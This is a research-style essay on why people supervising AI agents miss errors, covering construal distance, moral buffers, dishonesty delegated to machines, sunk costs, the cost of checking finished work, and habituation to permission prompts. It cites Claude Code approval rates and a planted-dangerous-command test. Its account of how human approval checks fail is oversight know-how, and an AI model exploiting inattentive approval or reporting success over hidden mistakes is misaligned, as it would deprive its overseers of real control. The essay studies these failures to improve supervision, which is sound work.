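A different explanation is that the consequences of an action seem remote. Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, proposed that people think more abstractly about things that are further from their direct experience. The theory describes four kinds of distance: time, space, social distance, and how hypothetical an event is. For example, it predicts that people planning to attend a wedding next year will think about celebrating a couple's love, but that the day before they will think about what to wear and how to get there.

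The household agent can be placed on each dimension, though this is an inference from the theory and not something an experiment has shown:

- **Time:** he sees the lower monthly total today but may not look for the photographs until next year.
- **Space:** the files sit on a company's servers, and the agent closes the account through a page he may never open.
- **Social distance:** the vendor's staff are strangers to him, but the photographs belong to his partner, which should make their loss feel close.
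- **Likelihood:** when he approves a cancellation, a mistaken match is only a possibility, and ten successful runs make it seem a remote one.

On balance, the theory predicts that he will think of the job as cutting household costs. He would ask what the files were only if he thought of it as closing a particular account with particular files in it. The prediction sounds right, but the evidence for the theory has become much weaker.

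*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the central claim of construal level theory with data from 11,775 participants across 78 laboratories. Each participant saw a near or distant version of a situation on one of the four dimensions of psychological distance. They then completed a questionnaire that describes everyday actions in two ways, by purpose and by method. Locking a door, for example, can be described as securing the house or as putting a key in the lock. People who choose the purpose more often count as thinking more abstractly.

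Distance made almost no difference. For time, the groups differed by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study that the researchers repeated. For space, the difference was 0.04, compared with 0.55, and for likelihood it was 0.03. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but this disappeared once the researchers accounted for some descriptions being more pleasant than others. A 2015 meta-analysis had found a medium-sized effect across the earlier literature, but according to Calderon and colleagues, a later reanalysis that corrected for bias put it near zero.

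The test used a single questionnaire and didn't examine whether distance affects behaviour directly, so some other version of the theory might survive. But the subscription example depends on the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly, and that claim failed the test. A simpler explanation is that the man thinks of the job in general terms because he gave the agent a goal and never had to work out the details. That would be true even if the photographs were on a drive in the next room and he needed them tonight.

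Users seem to care what agents do in the world. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students, most of them new to delegating to agents, used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They often put up with imperfect output, but they did not accept unauthorised actions on tasks that were irreversible or visible to other people. They were using it for the first time and under observation, so we can't tell from this how people feel after a year. But their reactions are hard to reconcile with the idea that acting through a computer automatically makes consequences seem remote.

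### The moral buffer

A person can know exactly what an agent is about to do and still not feel responsible for the outcome. Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems, used the term "moral buffer" for the way an interface might encourage this, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). A moral buffer is a psychological distance that an interface or an automated recommendation can create, and it lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She distinguished it from moral disengagement, which it makes easier. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for how people switch off self-criticism in order to do something reprehensible.

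Cummings wrote mainly about weapons and medical systems. She described US Patriot missile operators in Iraq who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and missiles that could strike from more than 1,000 miles away. Her main psychological evidence came from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give someone electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight and out of contact. She also suggested that people might treat the computer as another member of the group and do less as a result, as people often do in teams.

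Cummings argued for taking this possibility seriously but did not test it, and Milgram's experiments involved no automation. Milgram's participants also believed they were hurting someone, while the man with the agent believes he is saving money. A moral buffer therefore can't explain why he misses the mistake. At most, it might make him less inclined to look for mistakes.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on supervisors. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did, and participants then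 rated their moral responsibility.

Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Having two, four or six made no significant difference, so feeling responsible seems to depend on having a real choice at all. Participants with one action could still reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions, presumably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A user who wants the job done may likewise feel that "Allow" is the only choice, even if the designer sees "Deny" as a second one.

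The group with one option also made better decisions, because the AI had removed the bad options. Restricting people's choices can therefore make a system safer but its supervisor less engaged. The study doesn't show that feeling less responsible made anyone careless, since it measured responsibility only once, after the crash. People whose only option led to a crash were arguably right to feel less responsible for it.

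People may check more carefully when they feel responsible. Skitka found a correlation between handing over responsibility and making more errors, but it couldn't establish which led to the other. A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, is better evidence. According to Cummings, participants in a simulated flight who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. But having to explain oneself to an experimenter is a stronger pressure than a private feeling, so the result doesn't show that the feeling alone would be enough to reduce errors.

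### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on what people will ask a machine to do for them. It uses a standard test of honesty in which participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, using one of three ways to instruct it.

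| How the rolls were reported | Participants in the first study | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant reported each roll | 152 | about 95% |
| The participant gave the machine a rule for each number | 142 | about 75% |
| The participant picked example data for the machine to learn from | 150 | about 50% |
| The participant set a dial between accuracy and profit | 153 | about 15% |

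A second study with 801 people gave very similar figures, although participants could choose whether to delegate and only about half did. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's moral reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule that turns a two into a six has to state the lie explicitly, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

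The four percentages are not quite comparable. The dial had seven settings and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so a participant who moved it slightly out of curiosity would count as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead. They also collected many measures of moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so an explanation based on moral discomfort fits the behaviour, but participants' reported feelings don't directly support it.

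People mostly instruct today's agents in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions are less alarming. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for the same task. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules, and participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from other people. A fourth study, about reporting income for tax, found a small difference: people instructed machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans to declare 85.0%. Much of the effect may come from being able to leave the details to someone else, whether a person or a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* mentions an experiment in which people who could choose a human to share out money for them tended to pick those who would give away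 the least. But its own experiment found that delegating to artificial agents made people behave more cooperatively.

All of this is indirect evidence about supervision. Köbis and colleagues measured what people asked a machine to do before it acted, and the participants gained money from the cheating. Supervisors have to notice something they never asked for, while it happens or afterward, and it will usually cost them money. A person who would let a machine lie about dice may still check its bank transfers carefully.

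The appeal of not knowing the details might carry over to supervising agents. Suppose a user would rather not know whether his agent told a small lie to get a refund. He can avoid finding out by giving it a broad goal like "get my money back" and then not reading the trace. He would then also miss any honest mistakes in the same steps. No one has shown that users do this, but it would be easy to test by comparing how much of a trace people read when it might contain something convenient but improper with how much they read when it would not.

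### Can distance make a better reviewer?

There is a reasonable case that distance can help supervision rather than harm it. People who feel responsible for a decision sometimes defend it when it goes wrong, and put in more effort or money. Someone who doesn't feel that the agent's work is his own has less to defend. He might read the list of duplicates the way an editor reads a stranger's draft, and say without embarrassment that the second pair is wrong.

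Direct evidence for this is lacking. The flight task and the ghost game measured agency, but participants didn't have to find mistakes. The drone study gave its least responsible group the best options, so that group's better decisions don't show how detachment affects people. The accountability experiment suggests the opposite, since people checked better when they had to answer for what they did. But they were answering for how they handled the task as it went along, and had no earlier decision of their own to protect.

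The two ideas may be compatible. Distance from the original work helps an outside auditor, but she still feels responsible for the review because she has to sign the audit. Agents are likely to give users that distance without the sense of responsibility. Users also aren't very independent reviewers, because they chose to delegate, want the job finished and will have to sort out any problem they find.

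An experiment could separate these influences by asking people to review the same twenty steps, with the same planted errors, after doing the work themselves, delegating it to an agent or receiving it from a stranger. Half of each group would know beforehand that they had to explain their review. If distance makes people less defensive, those who delegated the work should catch more errors than those who did it themselves, even among people who didn't have to explain their review.

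## Why finished work is costly to challenge

Reviewers with nothing of their own to defend may still leave a mistake alone because fixing it seems more trouble than it is worth. They can reject a recommendation by not following it, but to reject a finished result they have to find out what happened, undo it and perhaps explain the change to other people.

Momentum means that a chain of actions becomes harder to stop, check or undo as the agent completes more steps. No study appears to have measured it as a single thing. Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, lists "accumulated momentum" among the things that can make it prohibitively hard to refuse an agent's request for confirmation, so that the user technically authorises what the agent has in effect decided. The paper is an argument about regulation, presents no data, and doesn't separate momentum into parts that could be tested.

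At least five things discourage a supervisor from challenging finished work: the effort of checking it, the difficulty of undoing steps that depend on one another, a preference for leaving things as they are, reluctance to waste work already done, and concern about how others will react to an objection. Even a perfectly rational supervisor would consider the first two. Reluctance to waste work is usually a mistake, because keeping a bad result doesn't recover the effort spent on it. The preference for leaving things as they are and the concern about others' reactions can be good reasons not to intervene, or merely excuses.

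### How a mistake spreads

Passi and Singh describe another task from the biology laboratory where an agent used one fly to represent the whole group. In this task, an agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. It had to convert positions into speeds, smooth them, apply a cutoff and align the result with a separate file that recorded when the fly was walking. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame, but the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

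The lead researcher could check such work quickly by looking at a graph. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the graph don't alternate, something has gone wrong. But the lines can still alternate when the labels are one frame off, and finding that error requires comparing the labels with the movement itself. The effort of checking therefore depends on the kind of mistake as well as the length of the trace.

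How much work a mistake takes to fix depends on what the agent has built on it. Before the agent uses the labels, correcting the frame count could be a small change. Once the labels have gone into a results file, a plot and a written summary, someone has to redo all three. Passi and Singh warn that small early failures can compound until they are hard or even impossible to undo, though their cases illustrate the problem and don't measure how fast the repair work grows.

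An agent's work does not necessarily become harder to challenge with every step. If an agent renames twenty files, the user can change one name back without touching the other nineteen. Twenty steps are much harder to challenge when each one uses the result of the last, or when the agent has sent something to people outside the system.

### When a check is worth its cost

If a supervisor doesn't check, his expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do. If he does check, he pays for the check and, when he finds an error, for the repair. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when:

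P(error) × (loss − repair cost) > cost of checking

The rule assumes that a check finds every error and that fixing an error is no worse than accepting the loss from it. If fixing it is worse, the supervisor is better off leaving it uncorrected.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the others. Checking a step takes one minute, and the user loses 100 minutes if any errors go uncaught. (These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule.) A single recommendation needs no repair, because the user can ignore bad advice. Checking it saves him 0.02 × 100 = 2 minutes on average and takes one, so it is worth doing.

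If each step independently has a 2% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in twenty finished steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Checking all twenty takes 20 minutes, and whether that is worthwhile now depends on how much work a repair would take.

| Work to check | Chance of an error | Repair cost (minutes) | Average gain (minutes) | Cost of checking (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
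| One recommendation | 2% | 0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Twenty finished steps | 33% | 10 | 29.9 | 20 |
| Twenty finished steps | 33% | 40 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Twenty finished steps | 33% | 60 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Five finished steps | 9.6% | 10 | 8.6 | 5 |

Checking all twenty steps is no longer worth the time once repair takes more than about 40 minutes. A sensible person could then leave the work unchecked, even though an error is over sixteen times as likely as it was for the single recommendation.

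Checking after every five steps is worthwhile if a repair at that point takes only 10 minutes. Four such checks take 20 minutes, the same as one review at the end. Including occasional repairs, they take about 24 minutes per run on average, compared with an expected loss of 33 minutes without any checks. They save time over a late review only because repairs are quicker, so the saving depends on placing the checkpoints before the time-consuming steps.

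These gains disappear quickly if people miss errors. If a check finds an error only half the time, the gain from checking five steps drops to about 4.3 minutes, which is less than the check takes. Reviewing all twenty steps at the end would take more time than it saved, even if repairs took no time. An interface that makes reviews quicker but shallower could therefore leave the user no better off.

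A user can also check only the riskiest step. Someone whose agent cancels subscriptions might spend a minute on the list of supposed duplicates and skip the arithmetic in the budget. That could provide most of the benefit of a full check with a small part of the effort, provided the user knows which step is riskiest.

This rule covers only a single run, so it gives no value to a later review when nobody can undo the damage. Such a review may still be worth doing, because it shows how often the agent makes mistakes and whether to trust it with the next job.

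### Telling bias from a sensible shortcut

The work needed to repair a mistake also affects whether a user counts as complacent. If repair takes an hour, a user who leaves the twenty steps unchecked isn't being complacent, even though a third of such runs contain a mistake. Whoever let the agent run for twenty steps without stopping may be at fault instead.

Skipping a check would be a mistake if the supervisor had misjudged how often the agent errs. Suppose ten runs have seemed to go well. If all ten were free of errors, that would be good evidence that the agent errs on less than 2% of steps, because an agent that erred on 2% of steps would complete ten clean runs in a row less than 2% of the time. But if the supervisor never checked the runs, he knows only that he didn't notice an error. Treating them as clean makes the next check look less worthwhile than it is.

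He may also count the wrong losses. If the agent deletes his partner's photographs, most of the loss falls on the partner, so a check that isn't worth his time when he counts only his own losses may be worth it when he counts both of theirs. Or he may count time that he or the agent has already spent, which the rule leaves out because he can't recover it whatever he decides.

An experiment could test whether momentum discourages people from challenging an agent's work, beyond their reasonable concern about the effort of correcting it. Researchers could give everyone the same faulty result, with the same harm from the error, the same checking time and the same repair work, but tell some people that the agent took three steps and others that it took thirty. If people challenged the thirty-step result less often, the effort of correcting it could not explain the difference.

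### Reluctance to waste work

The best-known research on sticking with a bad decision began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while others were told that someone else had already chosen. The students then saw how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. They gave far more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it.

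Later attempts to repeat the result have been less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used the same scenario in Polish and analysed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well, and who had made the first choice had no significant effect.

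Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly. Białek and colleagues dropped this step from the replication because explaining a choice might also make people remember the details better. But having to explain a choice may be part of what makes people feel bound by it, so the replication may have created a weaker sense of responsibility.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, classes a 2022 replication attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's findings. Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but Staw's result is a poor guide to how often people using an agent would keep its bad work.

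In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied a related explanation, the sunk-cost effect, in which people carry on with something because they have already spent money, time or effort that they can't get back. In one of their scenarios, which many researchers have since borrowed, a company is developing a plane that radar can't detect when a rival brings out a better one. The money already spent is gone whether or not the company finishes the plane, so only future costs and benefits should matter.

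Arkes and Blumer distinguished the sunk-cost effect from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. *The feeling of throwing good money after bad* explains that dissonance can lead people to think better of a task they had little reason to do, whereas the sunk-cost effect may come from the unpleasant prospect of having invested for nothing. A supervisor who hates waste may therefore know that the agent's report is poor and keep it anyway. More evidence of the error won't help him much, but an easy way to replace the report might.

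Most research on the sunk-cost effect asks people to imagine spending a company's money. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery by doing a real task, then offered to exchange it for one that was plainly better. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse lottery. The tendency to value things more because one owns them accounted for only about a third of the effect. But Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse in their actual behaviour. The effect is real in some settings, but results from hypothetical stories may not carry over to real choices.

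The sunk cost effect may be weak when someone delegates a job in one sentence and makes dinner while the agent works, since they have invested almost nothing. A programmer who has spent an afternoon correcting a coding agent has much more to lose by starting again. People sometimes also take other people's investments into account. Białek and colleagues describe research by Christopher Olivola in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. It is an open question whether people would feel the same about an agent's ten minutes of computing. I would be surprised if they felt it as strongly, because nobody would be disappointed if the work were discarded.

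Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini language model. Working alone, the model put an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million into a failing division it had chosen, and $5.18 million into one a predecessor had chosen, so it showed no sign of escalation. But when two instances of the model decided together as peers, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. These results are weak evidence about current agents, because they come from one older model in a fictional company. Still, when a user asks a second agent to review the first one's work, the second may be no more willing to start again.

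### The pull of the existing state

People often stay with whatever will happen if they do nothing, which psychologists call the default effect. A related tendency, omission bias, is to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Both could lead users to leave an agent's mistakes uncorrected, because once the agent has finished, its result is the default. If an agent cancels a subscription and the user wrongly restores it, he has caused the problem himself, whereas if he leaves a wrong cancellation alone, he can blame the agent.

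This pull seems to depend on whether people know something is wrong. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, describe an experiment about two football coaches who both lose a match, one after changing his team and the other after leaving it alone. Of the participants, 78% thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret. Only 31% thought so when they learned that both teams had also lost their previous match, which suggests that people expect a coach to do something after a bad result.

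Feldman and Wong then tested whether this affects decisions to continue a failing project. They adapted the radar-plane scenario so that $5 million of a $10 million budget had already been spent and a rival had a better product. For some participants, the project would end unless they authorised more money, while for others it would continue unless they ordered a stop. If people simply preferred the default, the second group should have been more willing to continue.

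Instead, 82 students in Hong Kong were more willing to continue when continuing required action (an average of 57 out of 100) than when stopping did (40). Among 166 Americans in the second experiment, the gap was only about 9 points and could have been due to chance. Across all four experiments, the difference averaged 0.37 standard deviations in the same direction. People who had received bad news seemed to prefer the option that required action.

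This weakens the argument that users will leave an agent's work alone just because changing it takes action. But the participants all knew the project was in trouble, whereas an agent that has made a hidden mistake usually reports success. Its user is more like a coach whose team keeps winning, with no obvious reason to change anything. If that comparison holds, a clear warning that something may be wrong could help more than making the work easier to undo.

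The experiments also required every participant to give an answer, so they could not include people who mean to look into a strange charge, put it off until the weekend and then forget. This may be the most common way that an agent's users accept the default.

### Responsibility can work both ways

Staw's result seems to support the idea that people will find an agent's work easier to reject than their own, because delegating can weaken the feeling of responsibility. Even if they do, they may not reject it often enough.

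A user who doesn't feel responsible for choosing which accounts to close may still feel responsible for choosing to use the agent. If he recommended it to his colleagues, admitting that its report is wrong also means admitting that his recommendation was questionable.

He may also want the result for reasons unrelated to responsibility. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, both personal responsibility and an initial preference for an investment made people more likely to reinvest, and the two effects added together. Preference mattered whether the investment had succeeded or failed. Two earlier studies found that the effect of responsibility disappeared once researchers accounted for preference, so it isn't clear how much responsibility contributes on its own. Someone who badly wants a lower household budget might accept the agent's figures even if he doesn't feel that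 he produced them.

Finally, people may check better when they have to answer for their work, as the accountability experiment in the flight simulation suggested. A user who feels detached might therefore be willing to throw away bad work once somebody has shown him the mistake, but less likely to find it himself. Staw told every participant how the divisions had performed, so his experiment couldn't detect this problem.

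### Objecting to work and stopping it

Admitting a mistake can be embarrassing. Simonson and Staw (1992) argued that people would abandon failing decisions more easily if they had less need to justify themselves. For example, promising confidentiality should reduce the need to justify a decision to others, and showing people that a bad decision doesn't reflect on their ability should reduce the need to justify it to themselves.

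Objecting to an agent's work might be easier than objecting to a colleague's, since telling a program that it is wrong is less awkward. This difference shrinks once the work reaches other people. If the agent has asked a company for a refund, the user has to write again to withdraw the request. If it has circulated a report at work, correcting a number may mean telling a manager that last week's decision rested on an error. The awkwardness of objecting depends on who has relied on the result, so it can increase sharply after a single email and then stay the same for the next ten steps.

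Stopping an agent partway through avoids some of these problems but can create others. A stop button prevents later steps but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If an agent moving a company's files has deleted the old copies but not finished updating the links, stopping it may be worse than letting it finish. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

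Checking whether an agent has gone wrong takes time. If the agent completes a step every ten seconds, it will complete twelve more while a user reads the trace for two minutes before deciding to stop it. The user would usually do better to pause the agent before reading, as long as it can pause safely and pick up where it left off. If it can't, the user has to decide whether to interrupt it before knowing whether anything is wrong.

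## How repeated approval becomes a habit

When an agent asks for approval, it waits for an answer before it acts, so the person supervising it doesn't have to rush to stop it. If the household agent asked before every cancellation, the man with two storage accounts could take as long as he liked to decide about the one that holds the photographs. But by the time that prompt appeared, he might have answered hundreds of others about harmless steps and learned that the answer is always "Allow".

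Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. A supervisor habituated to approval prompts still sees each one and clicks a button, but barely reads it. This differs from complacency, in which the supervisor looks away from the agent. The agent's log will record the same approval whether or not the supervisor thought about it.

### Learning to click through

People formed this habit long before they had AI agents. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that indicated the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent, although earlier social psychology suggested that politeness would increase consent. People also accepted more blindly the more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the legal text that people click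 past to install a program. The researchers distinguished thoughtful answers from automatic ones by how long people took and whether they opened the online help.

Böhme and Köpsell presume that licence agreements have taught people to treat any similar dialog box as an obstacle. If so, users may bring a habit learned from other software to a new agent's first prompt. An unfamiliar layout might get more attention, at least until users got used to it.

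However, people don't click through everything. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million security warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed users in ordinary use. The warnings covered malicious software, phishing (sites that trick people into giving away passwords) and certificate errors, which mean the browser can't verify a site's identity.

| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
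|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost always right. Certificate warnings often result from a badly configured server, so people who ignored them had usually learned, correctly, that these warnings are often false alarms. Most approval prompts resemble certificate warnings because the action awaiting approval is usually fine.

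In Chrome, people clicked through warnings about the most common certificate error more often and faster than warnings about other certificate errors. That error accounted for 56% of certificate warnings, and people continued past 82% of those, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 18% of the warnings, and people continued past 57% of those, about half the time within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue. The data are consistent with that interpretation, but they compare different errors and don't follow the same person through repeated warnings, so something else about the errors could explain part of the difference.

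Extra clicks didn't seem to make people reconsider. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past a certificate warning, and 84% of those who made the first two also made the third. They may have made one decision at the start and then carried it out.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

Even a reviewer who is still trying to read every prompt may miss dangerous actions because they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a task loosely like checking luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, even though they received feedback on their answers.

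According to a common explanation described by Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people miss rare targets because they want stronger evidence before reporting one and give up the search sooner. Both would be sensible if all errors were equally bad, since someone who always answered "no tool" would be right 99% of the time when tools are present in only 1% of searches. The strategy fails in baggage screening because missing a weapon is much worse than opening a harmless bag.

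Some of the misses happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. People without that key missed 10% of tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. People with it missed 4% and 10%, respectively. Before making corrections, the group with the key had missed 27% of the rare tools, so people realised almost at once that they had pressed the wrong key in most of these cases.

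Inattention may account for much of the rest. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 60 people searched for a T among Ls. The T appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the rare-target effect. But the researchers relied on self-reports and couldn't control whose mind wandered, so the result doesn't establish that mind wandering caused the misses.

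The two explanations have different implications for approval prompts. If the agent waited a few seconds before acting, someone who clicked "Allow" too quickly could take it back. The delay wouldn't help someone whose mind had wandered, because they wouldn't know they had made a mistake.

Professionals miss rare targets too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study in which researchers slipped 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The session differed from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that people trained to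 inspect luggage also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they become rare, and that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success.

A particular kind of target can be much rarer than targets in general, and people are more likely to miss the rare kinds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a game about finding illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent's user might get used to refusing one common kind of bad command and still miss a kind they have never seen.

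These percentages don't apply directly to approval prompts. Anyone who looks at the right spot in a picture can see the tool, but a prompt to cancel the second storage account looks correct unless the reader remembers what the account is for. Still, the experiments suggest that people put in less effort when they rarely find anything, and people rarely find a problem when an agent asks about every step.

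### What an approval rate can show

The obvious way to look for habituation is to count how often people approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing and running software, approve 97% of its permission prompts. The post acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but says that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. An earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

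The approval rate alone can't show that. If 1 prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of prompts, a higher rate than Claude Code's users have. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each answer 1,000 prompts, 5 of them dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 5 of 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
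| Catches every danger but is fussy | 5 of 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Misses every danger and is fussy | 0 of 5 | 30 | 97% |
| Clicks "Allow" every time | 0 of 5 | 0 | 100% |

The two fussy reviewers have the same approval rate, although one stops every dangerous command and the other stops none. In general:

approval rate = 1 − (p × h) − ((1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of prompts that are dangerous, h is the share of dangerous prompts the reviewer refuses, and f is the share of safe prompts the reviewer refuses. When p is 0.5%, going from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by only half a percentage point. A slight change in how often people refuse safe commands would hide it. (The figure of 1 in 200 is only an illustration, since Anthropic doesn't report how many real prompts are dangerous.)

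The approval rate also depends on which prompts people still see. Akhawe and Felt describe someone who leaves one site after a certificate warning but ignores the warning for another site and visits it nine times. Firefox remembered exceptions by default, so it would have warned her about the second site only once. She would have clicked through one of her two warnings, a rate of 50%. Chrome would have warned her on every visit, so the same behaviour would have produced a rate of 90%.

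Claude Code's users similarly change which permission requests they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule allowing some commands to run without asking. Sixty-two per cent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can run programs and delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. The 97% therefore leaves out many of the actions that people had decided not to review. The mix of users and prompts may also have changed, so the rise from 93% to 97% is not enough to conclude that users became less careful.

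These settings are better evidence that people find the prompts tiresome than the approval rate is, but they don't prove that people are careless. Letting an agent run a harmless test without asking is sensible, but letting it run any Python program is much riskier, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that people scrutinise plans more.

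People may well notice a problem more easily in a plan than in a later approval prompt, because a plan arrives at a natural pause and describes the work in ordinary language. If the household agent proposed to "match charges by company name and cancel duplicates", the man might remember his partner's account, but he might not think of it when later prompted to cancel one particular subscription.

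But people sometimes reject a plan that has no mistakes in it. The man might decide to leave the subscriptions until next month, or realise while reading the plan that he also wants cheaper insurance. A programmer might prefer another way of solving the problem. Plans also give people more to disagree with than single commands do. If a third of plans need changes and only 1 command in 200 is dangerous, someone who reads both with equal attention will reject a far larger share of the plans.

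The 39% is evidence against the idea that people approve whatever an agent proposes. Researchers would need to know what was wrong with the rejected plans, and how many faulty plans people accepted, to tell how closely people read them. Users' next messages could help show why they rejected a plan. For example, "you've confused the two accounts" is a correction, while "let's do the insurance first" is a new request.

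### The planted command

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measures something much closer to vigilance. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a study environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

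143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused it when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The base-rate problem doesn't arise here because the experimenters knew which command was dangerous. The overall result is also too large to be a sampling fluke, because with this many people the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 16%. The result applies to people at work only to the extent that they behave like the testers.

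Real users might do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. Laboratory studies of browser warnings have the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe one in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 36% of people who used their own bank passwords ignored a certificate warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were playing a role with made-up passwords.

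Other features of the experiment might make real users look better than they are. People who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. A prompt to cancel the wrong storage account would be much harder to catch. It also isn't clear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's users. They are described as professional testers in the post but as developers in a chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

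The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people at different stages. The post doesn't say whether the timing of that command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

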